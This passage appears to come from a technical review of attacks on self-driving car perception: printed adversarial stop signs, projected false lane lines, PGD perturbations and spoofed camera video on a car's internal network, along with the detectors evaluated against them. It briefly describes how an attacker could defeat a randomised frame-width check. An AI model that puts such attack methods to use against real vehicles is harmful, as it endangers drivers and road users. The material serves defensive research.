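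Chen and colleagues tested their consistency detector on a moving vehicle. They printed a stop sign designed to fool an object-detection model, then drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled that model at distances of 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which outlines objects, still recognised it. The detector recorded an alert about the disagreement but did not pass it on to the driving software.

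The trial by Chen and colleagues shows that the method can work outside a digital dataset, but not how often. They did not report error rates or describe any runs toward an ordinary stop sign, which would be needed to measure false alarms. A larger trial would also need careful labels, because every frame showing the altered sign is attacked, but the attack may succeed only at certain distances.

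Chen and colleagues also tested a detector-aware attack, though only digitally. It was designed to fool both models at once and make their wrong answers agree. Its average consistency score was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images and 0.34 for an attack that fooled both models but wasn't designed to make them agree. The detector still had an AUROC of 95%. But the attack ruined almost all of both models' output instead of hiding a single object.

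In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track in front of a small robot car. Each attack run consisted of five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, so the labels came from the elapsed time. They made ten runs for each attack and ten without one. They also made sham runs, following the attack procedure without changing anything.

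The extra runs matter because the car is on a different part of the track during the attack. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering changes against the average over a complete run without an attack, so a bend in the later part of the track could look like an effect of the attack. Only a comparison with the same stretch in the other runs would rule that out.

They compared the traces that different attacks left in the car's behaviour:

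| Attack | Average steering change | Change in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | −6.5% | 4.0% |
| PGD | 0.42 | +3,360% | 68.5% |
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | +2.1% | 0.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using these traces to recognise attacks, but they did not build and score a detector. The projected lines leave almost no trace except in the steering, where an alarm would have to distinguish them from a real bend. PGD is easy to recognise in the table because it ran on the car's own processor. Deng and colleagues found that changes calculated in advance leave almost no such trace.

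The PGD settings are also unusual. The attack started from random noise of up to 1 on the model's input scale, or about 57 of the 255 brightness levels. It then took ten steps of 0.01, which could move each value by at most 0.1, so most of the change was probably random noise. The steering error may therefore reflect the model's response to noise more than its response to PGD.

### False video in a car's network

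An attacker who has broken into a car's internal network could replace the camera's video instead of altering the scene. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, built a tool that does this and tested it on a Kia Niro fitted with an extra camera. The tool can replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe or a small patch with an image of a stop sign or red light. The attacker wants the car to stop so that someone can steal it or its cargo.

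They first tested two detectors that look for sudden changes between frames. One compares the colours of successive frames, and the other follows small features such as corners from one frame to the next. They took 10,000 pairs of successive frames from their own drives and 100,000 from BDD100K. Each pair appeared once unchanged and once with a forgery in the second frame, so the clean and attacked versions show the same scene.

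On the study's own recordings, the colour detector separated every full-frame stop sign from the clean images. It missed fewer than 1% of full-frame red lights only when it also flagged more than 5% of clean frames. On BDD100K, both detectors did no better than guessing when the forgery was a small patch, because the patch changed too little of the image to stand out from ordinary movement.

This dataset also leaves out pairs of forged frames, which *AD²* includes. In a longer demonstration, the two detectors raised alarms when the forged video began and ended, but not in between, because each forged frame resembled the one before. A test that counted only the first forged frame would not reveal this weakness.

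Peri and Wool's better defence actively changes the video. For every frame, it asks the camera for a slightly different width, chosen at random, and checks whether the frame that arrives has it. Because the camera sometimes responds one frame late, the detector accepts either of the last two widths. If it uses b random bits per frame, there are 2^b possible widths, and the predicted chance of catching a forged frame of fixed width is

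(1 − 1/2^b)²

The road tests took place in May and June 2024, by day and night, in the city and on highways. The testers recorded about an hour and a half of video in 30-second segments and sent forged full frames during half of the segments.

| Random bits | Possible widths | Predicted detection rate | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 16–19% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 39–44% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 69–75% |

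All 12 measured rates for each number of bits in each of four driving conditions are below the formula's prediction, although Peri and Wool describe the fit as close. Some assumption behind the formula evidently does not quite hold.

Even with three bits, the detector misses at least a quarter of forged frames, which would be a poor TPR in an ordinary test. But a car wouldn't stop for a single forged frame. Peri and Wool estimate that it would have to see the false stop sign for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 frames in a row at 20 frames a second. The longest undetected run with three bits would have lasted 0.2 seconds at that rate, although they recorded at five frames a second. Because the defence chooses a new width every time, a miss on one frame makes a long series of misses only slightly more likely. Ordinary detectors lack this advantage because they tend to make the same errors on successive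 frames.

Forged stripes and patches do not change the width of the whole frame, so this check can't detect them. But if their width does not match, the stop sign comes out slanted and sometimes in the wrong colours, and a vision model usually fails to recognise it. Peri and Wool tested this by adding forgeries to the recordings. With three bits, the longest run of recognisable signs would have lasted 0.15 seconds. They used a separate vision model to judge whether a car would have recognised the signs, so the tests did not show whether the Kia would have stopped.

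An attacker who knows about the defence can defeat it by preparing a version of the forgery for every possible width, then listening to the width requests and sending the matching version. Three random bits give only eight widths. Peri and Wool acknowledge this and say that authenticating the connection cryptographically would be a more complete defence, though more complex to install. Authentication would protect the video only after it leaves the camera, so a printed patch or a laser could still get through.
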